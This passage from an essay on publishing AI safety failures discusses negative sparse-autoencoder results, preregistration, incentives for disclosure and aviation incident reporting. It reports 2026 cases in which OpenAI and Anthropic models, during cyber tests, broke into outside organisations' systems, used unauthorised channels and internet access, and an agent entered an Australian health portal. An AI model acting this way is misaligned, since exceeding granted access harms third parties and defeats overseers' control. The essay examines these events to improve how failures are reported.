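Some safety teams at companies do publish their failures. A well-known example concerns sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret an AI model by breaking its internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Many researchers worked on the technique because they hoped each component would correspond to a concept a person could understand.

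In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. The training set had 4,046 examples, some containing jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. To test whether each detector worked on unfamiliar material, they used a second set of 3,850 examples with different sources and jailbreaks.

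Linear probes were almost perfect on both sets. A detector that used a single component of the autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 components fitted them well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team suspected that the autoencoders' training data lacked conversations, so it trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. Testing this obvious explanation for the failure makes the negative result more convincing.

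The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although the autoencoders had been of some use, such as helping the team notice misleading formatting differences between harmful and harmless examples in its own data. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended. They say their results alone would not have justified the change of direction, and that several other negative results and a shortage of convincing successes also influenced them.

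One of those other results became a conference paper. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders at several tasks that had first seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. Subhash and Josh, the paper's two first authors, describe its results in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* as "substantially more negative" than those in a post they published a few months earlier. Readers who saw only the earlier post would have had too favourable a view. The paper is not fully independent confirmation of the DeepMind report, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

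Smith and colleagues published their findings as informal notes because they did not think the material suited a paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had previously released a similar collection of early findings, replications and negative results that did not meet its bar for a paper. This format makes a failure easier to write up, but it probably works best for a team that already has a reputation and an audience. The subject also helped, because many researchers had put work into sparse autoencoders and evidence against them was news. The failure of a training method that only one team had considered would attract much less attention, even if the study were just as careful.

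### Deciding to publish before the results are known

Journals can use registered reports to keep a study's results from affecting whether it is published. Reviewers assess the question and the method before the researchers run the experiment, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. Preregistration is a weaker measure. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, but no journal promises to publish the results.

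Preregistration mainly stops researchers from changing the question afterwards. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome. Among people who attended nearly every session, those with AI were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells (79.7 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent). Without the registration, the researchers could have presented this as the main result and the trial as a success. Even if AI had no effect, a team that tested five unrelated tasks separately would have about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

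According to Bell and Kampman, registered reports have helped psychologists publish more null findings. Some of this increase may come from the choice of studies, since researchers might use the format for riskier ideas or for replications they expect to fail. Even so, the format removes a reason to hide a null result, because publication is already guaranteed. Reviewers can also catch a sample that is too small before anyone pays for the experiment, which is valuable when training a model is expensive.

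Machine learning conferences have held workshops for preregistered papers, but Karl and colleagues say the practice has not caught on, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need to stay flexible. A researcher exploring why a model deceives people may change her question every week. Preregistration suits a team testing whether a particular fix works. As a compromise, Karl and colleagues suggest that authors first submit a paper with the results removed, then add them for a second round of review. This reduces bias among reviewers, but it doesn't help with failures that authors never submit.

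*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry for the whole field, linked to a journal that would publish results regardless of outcome. Researchers could see what others had already tried, and AI systems might eventually combine thousands of small studies. But someone competent would have to check the entries, and companies would probably keep their research out. Leaving out dangerous experiments might also create visible gaps that draw attention to them. The post concludes that the registry's drawbacks probably outweigh its benefits. It suggests cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from respected researchers.

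That verdict seems reasonable for a registry that every safety researcher would have to use. A grant is easier to try than a registry, and it would pay for the time a write-up takes, which was only two weeks in the invented case. The funder would still need a way to choose which failures to pay researchers to write up.

### AI systems that record and sell failures

AI systems could make negative results much easier to write up. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) discusses this possibility for a system in which AI agents would run experiments and trade the results. An agent could write up every failed experiment automatically. These reports may also become more necessary, because agents built on similar models may have the same ideas and repeat the same mistakes.

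Making failures easier to write up does not remove the competitive reason to keep them private, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest ways to pay for sharing them. One is a registry that sells summaries by subscription and charges extra for full details. In another, each institution publishes a hash of every experiment, a short code computed from the experiment's settings that does not reveal them. Before starting work, an agent would compute the hash of its own plan and look for a match. If it found one, it could pay to see what happened.

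The hash registry would have difficulty matching similar experiments, because a small change in the settings produces a completely different code. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the registry would need a standard way of describing experiments. A match could also give away the result. If someone ran the same experiment two years ago and never announced a success, it probably failed, so the agent may not need to pay to find out.

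Paying for failures also encourages people to produce them. An institution could run thousands of pointless experiments that others are likely to look up, or invent a failure to discourage a rival from a promising idea. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each seller put down a deposit, which it would lose if an audit exposed fraud. They admit that this would favour rich institutions, which can afford to tie up more money.

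As a simpler starting point, Ding proposes that automated laboratories record failed trials and anomalies as they occur, along with the conditions that produced them. In support, Ding cites a materials chemistry project where a model trained on past experiments, including failures, recommended conditions that worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions chosen by human experts. This shows that the model was useful, but isolating the value of the failures would require a comparison with the same model trained only on successes.

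Neither proposal has been tested on AI safety research. Automatic records seem more promising, because safety experiments already run on computers and leave logs. A safety team could start by keeping such records for its own use, which would at least stop a new employee from repeating a failure that her predecessor never wrote up.

### Do most failures teach anything?

An experiment can fail for many reasons, such as poorly chosen settings or a mistake in the code, and most of them reveal little about the idea behind it. Karl and colleagues argue that positive results have the same weakness, since a method may appear to work only because its inventors picked favourable data. They conclude that reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases.

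This reply is only partly convincing. A working method is useful even if its inventors misunderstand why it works, but other teams may learn nothing about their own chances from an unexplained failure. This objection applies more to some failures than others, because how much other teams can learn depends on how likely the method seemed to work beforehand and how good the team that tried it was.

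Suppose researchers give a new safety method a 50 per cent chance of working. If it does work, a careful team would get it to work 90 per cent of the time, and a careless team only 40 per cent. Neither team ever reports a false success. A failure by the careful team lowers the chance that the method works from 50 to about 9 per cent, so other teams should probably try something else. A failure by the careless team lowers it only to about 38 per cent. If the method had just a 5 per cent chance to begin with, even the careful team's failure would change little, because almost everyone expected it.

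In line with this arithmetic, Karl and colleagues advise reviewers to favour negative results that are surprising, come with usable code and include an analysis of what went wrong. Such results have led to important work. In 1994, Bengio and colleagues showed that a common type of neural network had trouble learning from events far back in a sequence, because the training signal faded along the way. Researchers later designed a new kind of network to overcome the problem. The discovery that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it was also a negative result about existing methods, and it started a field of research on making networks more robust.

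We can learn little about the average failure from famous examples like these, and Karl and colleagues don't want negative results to make up most of the literature. When a plausible method fails a careful test, the result deserves a full paper, particularly if other teams are about to try the method. For most other failures, a searchable note with the settings, the number of trials and the suspected cause would be enough. A team considering the same idea could read it in a few minutes and decide whether the first attempt was good enough to rely on.

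## Failure data: why organisations hold it back

Teams usually leave failed experiments unpublished to save time or protect a head start. Organisations have more to lose from sharing failure data, because a record of a system behaving unsafely can embarrass them, help someone sue them or attract police attention. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an AI system had broken into its computers. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose system was responsible, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's models turned out to have carried out the intrusion during a test.

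Researchers who want to publish failure data seldom own it. If a failure harmed another company, that company may not want its weaknesses made public. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. It promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the rest for the time being to protect those organisations.

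### Incidents, near misses, test failures and root causes

Outsiders need different details to learn from different kinds of failure data. The invented refund case could produce four kinds of record:

| Record | Refund case | What an outsider needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | The model tells a customer that her refund has gone through, and she misses a rent payment | Which version of the model it was, its instructions and safeguards, what it did, what harm followed and how long nobody noticed |
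| Near miss | A clerk notices the false message and calls the customer in time | The same, plus what prevented the harm |
| Test failure | The model gives 240 false reports in 2,000 trials | The tasks, the settings, how the team judged the answers and how the test differed from normal use |
| Root-cause analysis | The developer traces the false reports to its training data | The evidence for that explanation, other causes the developer ruled out, warnings it missed and what it has changed |

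People can learn little from a near miss unless the record shows why nobody was harmed. If a routine check caught the problem by comparing the message with the payment log, other shops can copy that check, but if the clerk just happened to glance at the screen, the next customer may be harmed.

One event can produce several of these records. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could attack computer systems, and the test failures became incidents when the models reached real companies. OpenAI had something like a near miss first. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was communicating through an unauthorised channel and had internet access it should not have had. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, fixed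 part of the problem and resumed testing. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems about a week later.

The public learned on 26 August about the events of May and early July. Other developers could have used the information much sooner. Anthropic started looking for similar problems in its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so a warning in June might have started that search several weeks earlier. But a near miss has no outside victim to complain, and a company can easily treat it as something to repair internally.

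### What self-driving car companies fear they would reveal

Companies that build self-driving cars have faced the same choice for longer. American and European rules require them to report some crashes, often with only general facts such as the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. Even the most comprehensive public datasets lack the exact time of a crash, the car's speed and a detailed record of its movements, so outsiders can count crashes but can't learn much about how to prevent them.

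In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues tried to find out why companies share so little crash data. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes, each at a different organisation. Half came from the traditional car industry and half from specialised self-driving businesses. The video interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes and covered how people used the data, what they thought about sharing it and what they would like to change. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes.

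The first barrier they found is that the data contain expensive know-how. Interviewees worried that a competitor could use a crash dataset to infer four things:

- How the company defines a dangerous situation.
- How its machine learning systems are organised.
- Where its cars tend to fail.
- Who might be legally responsible for an event.

One interviewee's team had realised that a person lying on the ground often indicates a serious collision with a bicycle or motorcycle. A competitor who saw which scenes the team had collected could learn this without doing the work. Another interviewee said that much of his company's data came from unreleased prototypes, so publishing it would expose the company's plans. Finding the relevant moments in a huge volume of recordings is also costly. One company had a data annotation department of 600 to 700 people.

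The second barrier is that companies regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Several interviewees thought their own organisation led the industry in some part of the work. One suggested everybody hopes to have the only dataset with the secret in it. Yet the same people saw that it was wasteful for many companies to drive test cars around the same streets to collect the same data. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Strevens describes.

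None of the interviewees reported using outside crash data to design vehicles. The public data may be too thin to be useful, which would strengthen the case for sharing better data. Or one company's data may not transfer easily to another's cars and sensors, in which case sharing would help less than its supporters hope. The interviews can't show which explanation is right.

Interviewees thought privacy was a manageable problem, since companies already blur the faces of people on the street. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest it may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing data. This probably doesn't carry over to conversations with AI systems. Although a crash can still be studied after faces are blurred, removing everything personal from a conversation about debt or illness may also remove the reason the model failed.

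The worry about exposing know-how carries over better. A record of an agent at work can reveal a developer's internal tools and the layout of its systems, whereas a transcript of a customer's conversation reveals little about how the developer built its model. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident has a section on the company's testing environment. Outsiders need that section to understand the failure, but competitors might also find it informative.

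### Politics inside a company and the limits of twelve interviews

Sandhaus and colleagues also claim in their abstract that sharing data is political even within a company. This is plausible, because a department that spent years building a dataset could lose influence by giving it away, and a record of failures can make its owner look bad to senior managers. But the interviews offer little direct evidence for it, and the paper's detailed discussion of politics is mostly about competition between companies.

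OpenAI's account is better evidence that failure data can fail to reach the people who need it within a company, though it doesn't show that politics was the reason. The team that noticed the agent's behaviour in May had information that would have been useful during the July incident. The leaders who handled that incident didn't recognise how significant the agents' communication was, and OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated warnings. A company that struggles to pass warnings between its own teams will also struggle to warn its competitors. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to raise a concern and who can stop a test.

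Twelve interviews are enough to discover reasons that people give for withholding data. If one in five people in these jobs would raise a concern, there is about a 93 per cent chance that at least one of twelve randomly chosen interviewees would mention it. But the sample is too small to show how common each reason is or which matters most to a company's decision. It also wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people through their professional networks, which they acknowledge may have favoured those more willing to talk. The interviews represent a Western view, and nobody observed what the companies did.

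The mix of participants is another weakness. The paper describes all twelve as company employees, but its table of participants lists one as a professor and marks two others as having academic affiliations. Most were engineers, researchers or data specialists, and none was a lawyer. People who build datasets may think first of the know-how in them, while a company's lawyers might put liability first. One interviewee did raise a legal problem, saying that many rare events on the road involve drivers breaking the law, for instance by using a phone. Drivers might refuse to let companies record them if they thought the recordings would become public, so disclosure could leave companies with less data.

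Sandhaus and colleagues propose ways for companies to share lessons without handing over the underlying records. Companies could contribute dangerous scenarios to a common simulator without showing how their own cars handle them. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a test that reproduces the false refund message while keeping the customer's conversation private. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share data with universities, because this would help their reputation while limiting what competitors could see. Scientific recognition can therefore make some difference to companies, although interview answers about a hypothetical partnership are weak evidence of what employers would agree to.

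### Three disclosures in 2026

AI companies disclosed several serious failures in the summer and autumn of 2026. Three of the best-documented cases differ in who discovered the problem and who told the public:

| Event | Internal discovery | First public account | Who spoke first | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems, July | Early signs in late May; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | Short posts in July, then a technical report on 26 August |
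| Anthropic's models enter the systems of three organisations, from April | 23 and 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | A detailed post, with a promise of one redacted transcript |
| An OpenAI agent gains access to an Australian government health portal, June | By 10 September | 24 September | The Australian government | A company statement, then evidence to an inquiry |

In the first case, the victim, Hugging Face, publicly described the intrusion on 16 July but could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI, which had developed the model, did not yet know it was involved. It detected unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked this to the intrusion the next day and went public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called these findings preliminary and promised to publish more.

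The first account left out a good deal. It described one of the models as a "pre-release" system, which could suggest that customers would soon be using it. A week later, OpenAI explained in a seven-point update that the model was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. The update also disclosed that the models had used accounts on four other services in the incident. Hugging Face published its own post-mortem at about the same time, which, according to Fortune (2026), supplied evidence for OpenAI's claim that the models were trying to solve the test rather than cause damage. Outsiders did not learn of May's warning signs for another four weeks. OpenAI may not have understood their importance in July, so the omission doesn't show that it was hiding them.

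The much fuller August release included the technical report, a dated timeline and an explanation of why the models had behaved as they did. That explanation made it a root-cause analysis rather than just an announcement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a separate report on the models' behaviour. Outside investigation matters because a company that investigates itself can choose which causes to emphasise.

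Anthropic moved faster from discovery to publication. It began its review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents. It sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of them when it published its post on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so nobody noticed them for about three months. The company acknowledges that it could have found the problem sooner by checking the test environment better or watching the logs.

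The Australian case was the slowest to be disclosed. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI first notified the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public two weeks after that. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that revealed delays and worries within the government too.

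### What made the companies speak

Hugging Face had already published an account of the intrusion, hired investigators and gone to the police by the time OpenAI linked its own models to the attack. If OpenAI had stayed silent, someone else might have made the connection. OpenAI might have disclosed the incident even without that risk, but we can't tell from this case what it does when no victim has gone public.

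Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent because the two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. But it had less control over the secret once it had told its testing partner and the victims, any of whom could have gone public. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and Anthropic's post encouraged other developers to do the same. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that one company's candour can lead another to look for failures and report them.

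The post also gave Anthropic a chance to compare itself with a rival. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed: it had found them through its own review, its models had not needed to break out of the test environment, and its most recent model had stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic rightly warned that three isolated incidents do not make a controlled comparison, but readers may remember the comparison better than the warning.

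OpenAI's first post also had a commercial side. It said the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. A failure that demonstrates an impressive ability can help a company attract customers even while it alarms regulators. The shop's false refund message only makes the model look unreliable, so disclosing it has no such benefit. If companies weigh disclosure this way, the public will hear more about dramatic failures than about mundane ones, even if the mundane ones harm more people.

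In Australia, OpenAI told the affected government, which then told the public. Telling a victim privately lets it protect itself, but others with similar systems learn nothing until somebody publishes. OpenAI had said in July that it would continue to notify the owners of other affected services directly. A service owner may have its own reasons to keep quiet, especially if it failed to notice the intrusion.

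### Whether candour paid

OpenAI received some credit for its disclosure from Hugging Face, the company it had harmed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he was grateful for the collaboration. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, so its goodwill had practical value to OpenAI. Hugging Face also had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which had given it access to its models for cyber defence.

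On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details, while OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. When the report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings that the company had missed. That was a fair summary of an important finding, but it relied on evidence that OpenAI had published, and a vaguer report would have given critics less material.

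The press treated Anthropic's disclosure similarly. Chan (2026) reported in the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that the model had hacked three companies. Anthropic had said that its models did not deliberately try to escape, and that a misconfigured test had left them connected to the internet. Nolan (2026) described the disclosure as the second of its kind by a major AI developer that month. A company that discloses early can expect some unfriendly headlines, and readers may not notice that it found the problem itself.

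OpenAI faced a more serious political response in Australia. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and conveyed his "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government opened an investigation. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short".

The three cases are consistent with the idea that prompt disclosure harms an organisation less than late disclosure, but they don't establish it. The prime minister did complain specifically about the delay. However, the Australian victim was a government, and the breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, so it would probably have caused a political row even if OpenAI had reported it within a day. The cases also can't show that disclosure harms an organisation less than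 silence, because an incident that stays secret gets no hostile press coverage.

The consequences of disclosing an incident are also easy to confuse with those of the incident itself. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training, tightened its security and moved staff to safety work. A responsible company would have needed to do much of this even if nobody outside had found out. Disclosure adds embarrassment, legal exposure and questions from politicians, which a company can hope to avoid by saying nothing.

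### Why incident counts cannot rank companies

A simple count of published incidents punishes a company for finding and reporting its failures. The number that the public sees is roughly:

number of uses × incidents per use × share detected × share disclosed

Only the second term, the incident rate, measures how dangerous the company's systems are. Suppose two companies each run 100,000 tests. At the first, one test in 10,000 leads to an incident, so there are 10 incidents, and the company detects and discloses eight of them. At the second, one test in 2,500 leads to an incident, so there are 40, and the company detects 10 and discloses one. The first company's record looks eight times worse, although its systems cause incidents a quarter as often.

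Anthropic's count changed in this way. On 22 July it knew of no incidents of this kind, and two days later it knew of three. The count rose because the company had searched its records, not because its models had become more dangerous. A developer that didn't search would still have a count of zero.

A developer may also have few incidents to report because it ran few tests. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A smaller developer with the same underlying rate but only 10,000 runs would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding no incidents. This estimate treats the runs as independent, but four of the six came from a single faulty test, and such clustering would make finding no incidents even more likely.

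It is also not obvious what to count. Anthropic's disclosure could be counted as six test runs, three incidents or one announcement. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, groups all three intrusions under one event. The monitor's entries don't represent the OECD's official views, and the summary is AI-generated. Most people also refer to the OpenAI case as one incident, although OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and used accounts on several other services. A count also gives the same weight to a brief intrusion as to one that exposes thousands of private records.

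Disclosures can cluster because one company's disclosure prompts another's. A chart of announcements would show a sudden problem in July 2026, although Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Other developers may have had similar incidents, but nobody had published a comparable search of their records.

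A fair comparison would require an outside investigator to run the same search at every company, using the same definition of an incident and accounting for how many tests each had run and how serious the results were. A small random sample wouldn't be enough, because an investigator who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six that mattered. She would need automated searches and access to the full records. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review by METR with access to all the transcripts, which would give an outside investigator the full records at one company.

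Counts of reported failures are more useful for following a single company over time, provided it keeps looking for them equally hard. Reporting delays may be a better basis for comparing companies, because they don't penalise a developer for finding a problem. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of making the connection. The Australian government waited at least ten weeks from the event itself. These figures cover only the failures that somebody chose to disclose, so a company that reports nothing has no delays to measure unless the law requires it to report.

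## Protection, reward and duty as ways to obtain disclosure

An organisation that finds a failure in its own system can report it or hope that nobody else finds out. A simple condition, meant only as an illustration, describes this choice. The organisation discloses if

r + pL ≥ d

Here r is the reward for disclosing a failure, p is the chance that others will expose it if the organisation keeps quiet, L is the organisation's loss if they do, and d is its loss from disclosing.

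Suppose that r = 1, p = 0.2, L = 15 and d = 10. The left side is then 1 + 3 = 4, so the organisation conceals the failure. Any one of three changes would be enough to reverse its decision:

| Change | r + pL | d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | Conceal |
| Protection cuts d to 3 | 4 | 3 | Disclose |
| Better detection raises p to 0.6 | 10 | 10 | Disclose |
| A prize raises r to 7 | 10 | 10 | Disclose |

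A legal duty to report increases L, because an organisation caught hiding a failure also faces a penalty for hiding it. If p stays at 0.2, the penalty must add 30 to L, three times the cost of disclosure. A regulator that rarely detects concealment therefore needs severe penalties.

The condition leaves out the benefit of disclosure to everyone else and the motives of people who report a failure because they think it is right. It also treats the organisation as one person who already knows about the failure. But a company can avoid the decision by not searching its records, and an employee may want to disclose what her managers want to hide. Organisations can also disclose late or leave out the important details.

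### How a pilot reports a mistake

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States is a well-known attempt to lower d. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

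The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the system. It began operating in April 1976.

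NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of an incident or hazard. Her name is on a separate strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the relevant authority and the FAA with the name attached.
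3. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever could fix it.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more information. NASA then returns the strip to her as a dated receipt and keeps no copy.
5. NASA adds the most useful reports to a public database, without identifying details, and destroys the originals.

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may still learn about a violation in another way, such as from a controller. It can then record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

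- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

Confidentiality and immunity encourage reports in different ways. Confidentiality reduces d by making a report very unlikely to get the pilot into trouble. Immunity works more like insurance. If the FAA discovers the violation by other means, a pilot who reported it keeps her licence, while one who stayed silent could have hers suspended. Immunity is therefore valuable to pilots only because the FAA catches some violations without their help.

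NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or about 8,800 a month, and the total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots submitted over half of that month's reports.

### What the reports have achieved

NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. It has no authority to correct hazards, but others often act on its alerts. In one case Eisenbraun describes, controllers near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at night, although the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. The pilot's report was the second of its kind. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures. More recently, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking after NASA warned that pilots could misread it.

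NASA acknowledges that nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that people attribute much of the improvement to shared records of incidents. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period.

The reports can't be used to measure danger either. The FAA warns that NASA does not verify most of them and that many incidents go unreported, so researchers generally shouldn't use them to estimate trends. They are better for finding hazards nobody had thought to look for.

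### How much immunity matters

In 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the immunity. At the time, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report after anything close to a violation.

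Congressman John Burton replied that 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. The two sides compromised. Immunity now covers only the person who files the report, and the FAA can finish its investigation and record a violation.

Supporters of immunity pointed to an earlier FAA programme for reporting near collisions. Eisenbraun cites testimony that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, and that reports then fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the programme. However, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) and a later circular show that the immunity lasted four years, from 1968 to the end of 1971. Reports may have fallen, but the testimony is not reliable on the details.

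Supporters also said that reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over. Pilots' organisations began to support the system at the same time, and NASA offered an independence that the FAA could not, so the increase does not isolate the effect of immunity. The number of reports per year grew about twentyfold in the decades after the FAA narrowed the immunity. Increased air traffic and easier reporting through online forms may explain some of this growth, but it at least shows that a voluntary system can thrive without protecting everyone involved.

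There is better evidence that people stop reporting when they feel exposed. Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007) says a freedom of information law forced it to reveal the contents of reports in 1997. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 incident in which an airliner had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court did not punish them, but the journalist Julian Moxon writes that controllers then filed half as many reports. Neither case had a comparison group, but two falls of this size after similar events are hard to dismiss.

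Denmark changed its law in 2001 to make the reporting of aviation incidents mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. A paper published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes a "clear improvement in reporting" after two years. European Union rules now combine a duty to report these incidents with protection for those who report them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI.

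### What AI development lacks

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report failures. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting could make companies less afraid of being associated with unsafe systems. But several conditions that helped ASRS succeed don't exist in AI.

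An AI engineer has no licence that a regulator could suspend, so immunity like the FAA's would be worth little to her. She is more likely to fear losing her job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Such immunity would also do little for her employer, which fears lawsuits and lost customers, because the FAA's immunity covers only the FAA's own penalties. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate AI incident reports from legal liability. This would give companies more protection than the American system gives pilots, but it would be harder to justify if it left victims unable to claim compensation.

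Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but only a few companies build the most capable models, and a description of what a model did may reveal who made it. Aviation organisations agreed to support ASRS only after the FAA promised to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. Omitting an AI model's name would protect its developer, but other companies using the model would not know they were at risk.

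*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard AI incident reports replace free text with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide the individual cases. This would protect privacy but remove much of the detail needed to understand incidents. The FAA describes the written accounts in its database as a rich source for understanding hazards. A category such as "false statement to user" would not explain why a model wrongly told a customer that her refund had gone through.

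AI also has no equivalent of NASA, which collects pilots' reports. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists separate reporting schemes run by OpenAI, Mozilla, the non-profit MITRE and others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* found no scheme for broader incidents that committed a company or a government to respond. Pilots, by contrast, can see that their reports lead to new charts and runway markings, which gives them a reason to send more.

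By May 2024, two public databases of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, had recorded 905 and 657 incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). NASA received more reports in an average week of 2023 than either database had recorded in total. Anyone can submit an incident to either database, but neither offers an incentive for submitting. *FLARE-AI* describes the AI Incident Database as a collection of incidents reported in the news, so the database is unlikely to reveal failures that companies have kept secret.

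Aviation also has specialists who investigate accidents independently of airlines and regulators. *Beyond Training* argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them.

AI records can be much more accurate than pilots' reports. The FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. If an AI developer keeps complete logs, investigators who have access to them can check exactly what the model did.

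### Prizes and bounties

A prize can reward researchers for finding failures that would otherwise bring them little credit. In 2022, a group of AI researchers announced the Inverse Scaling Prize, worth up to $250,000 in total, for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. From 99 submissions, the organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, but decided that no entry deserved a first or second prize. They published the winning tasks so other researchers could test them on new models. Google researchers soon found that only four of the 11 tasks still showed the effect when they included a much larger model, so most of the failures were less general than they had first seemed.

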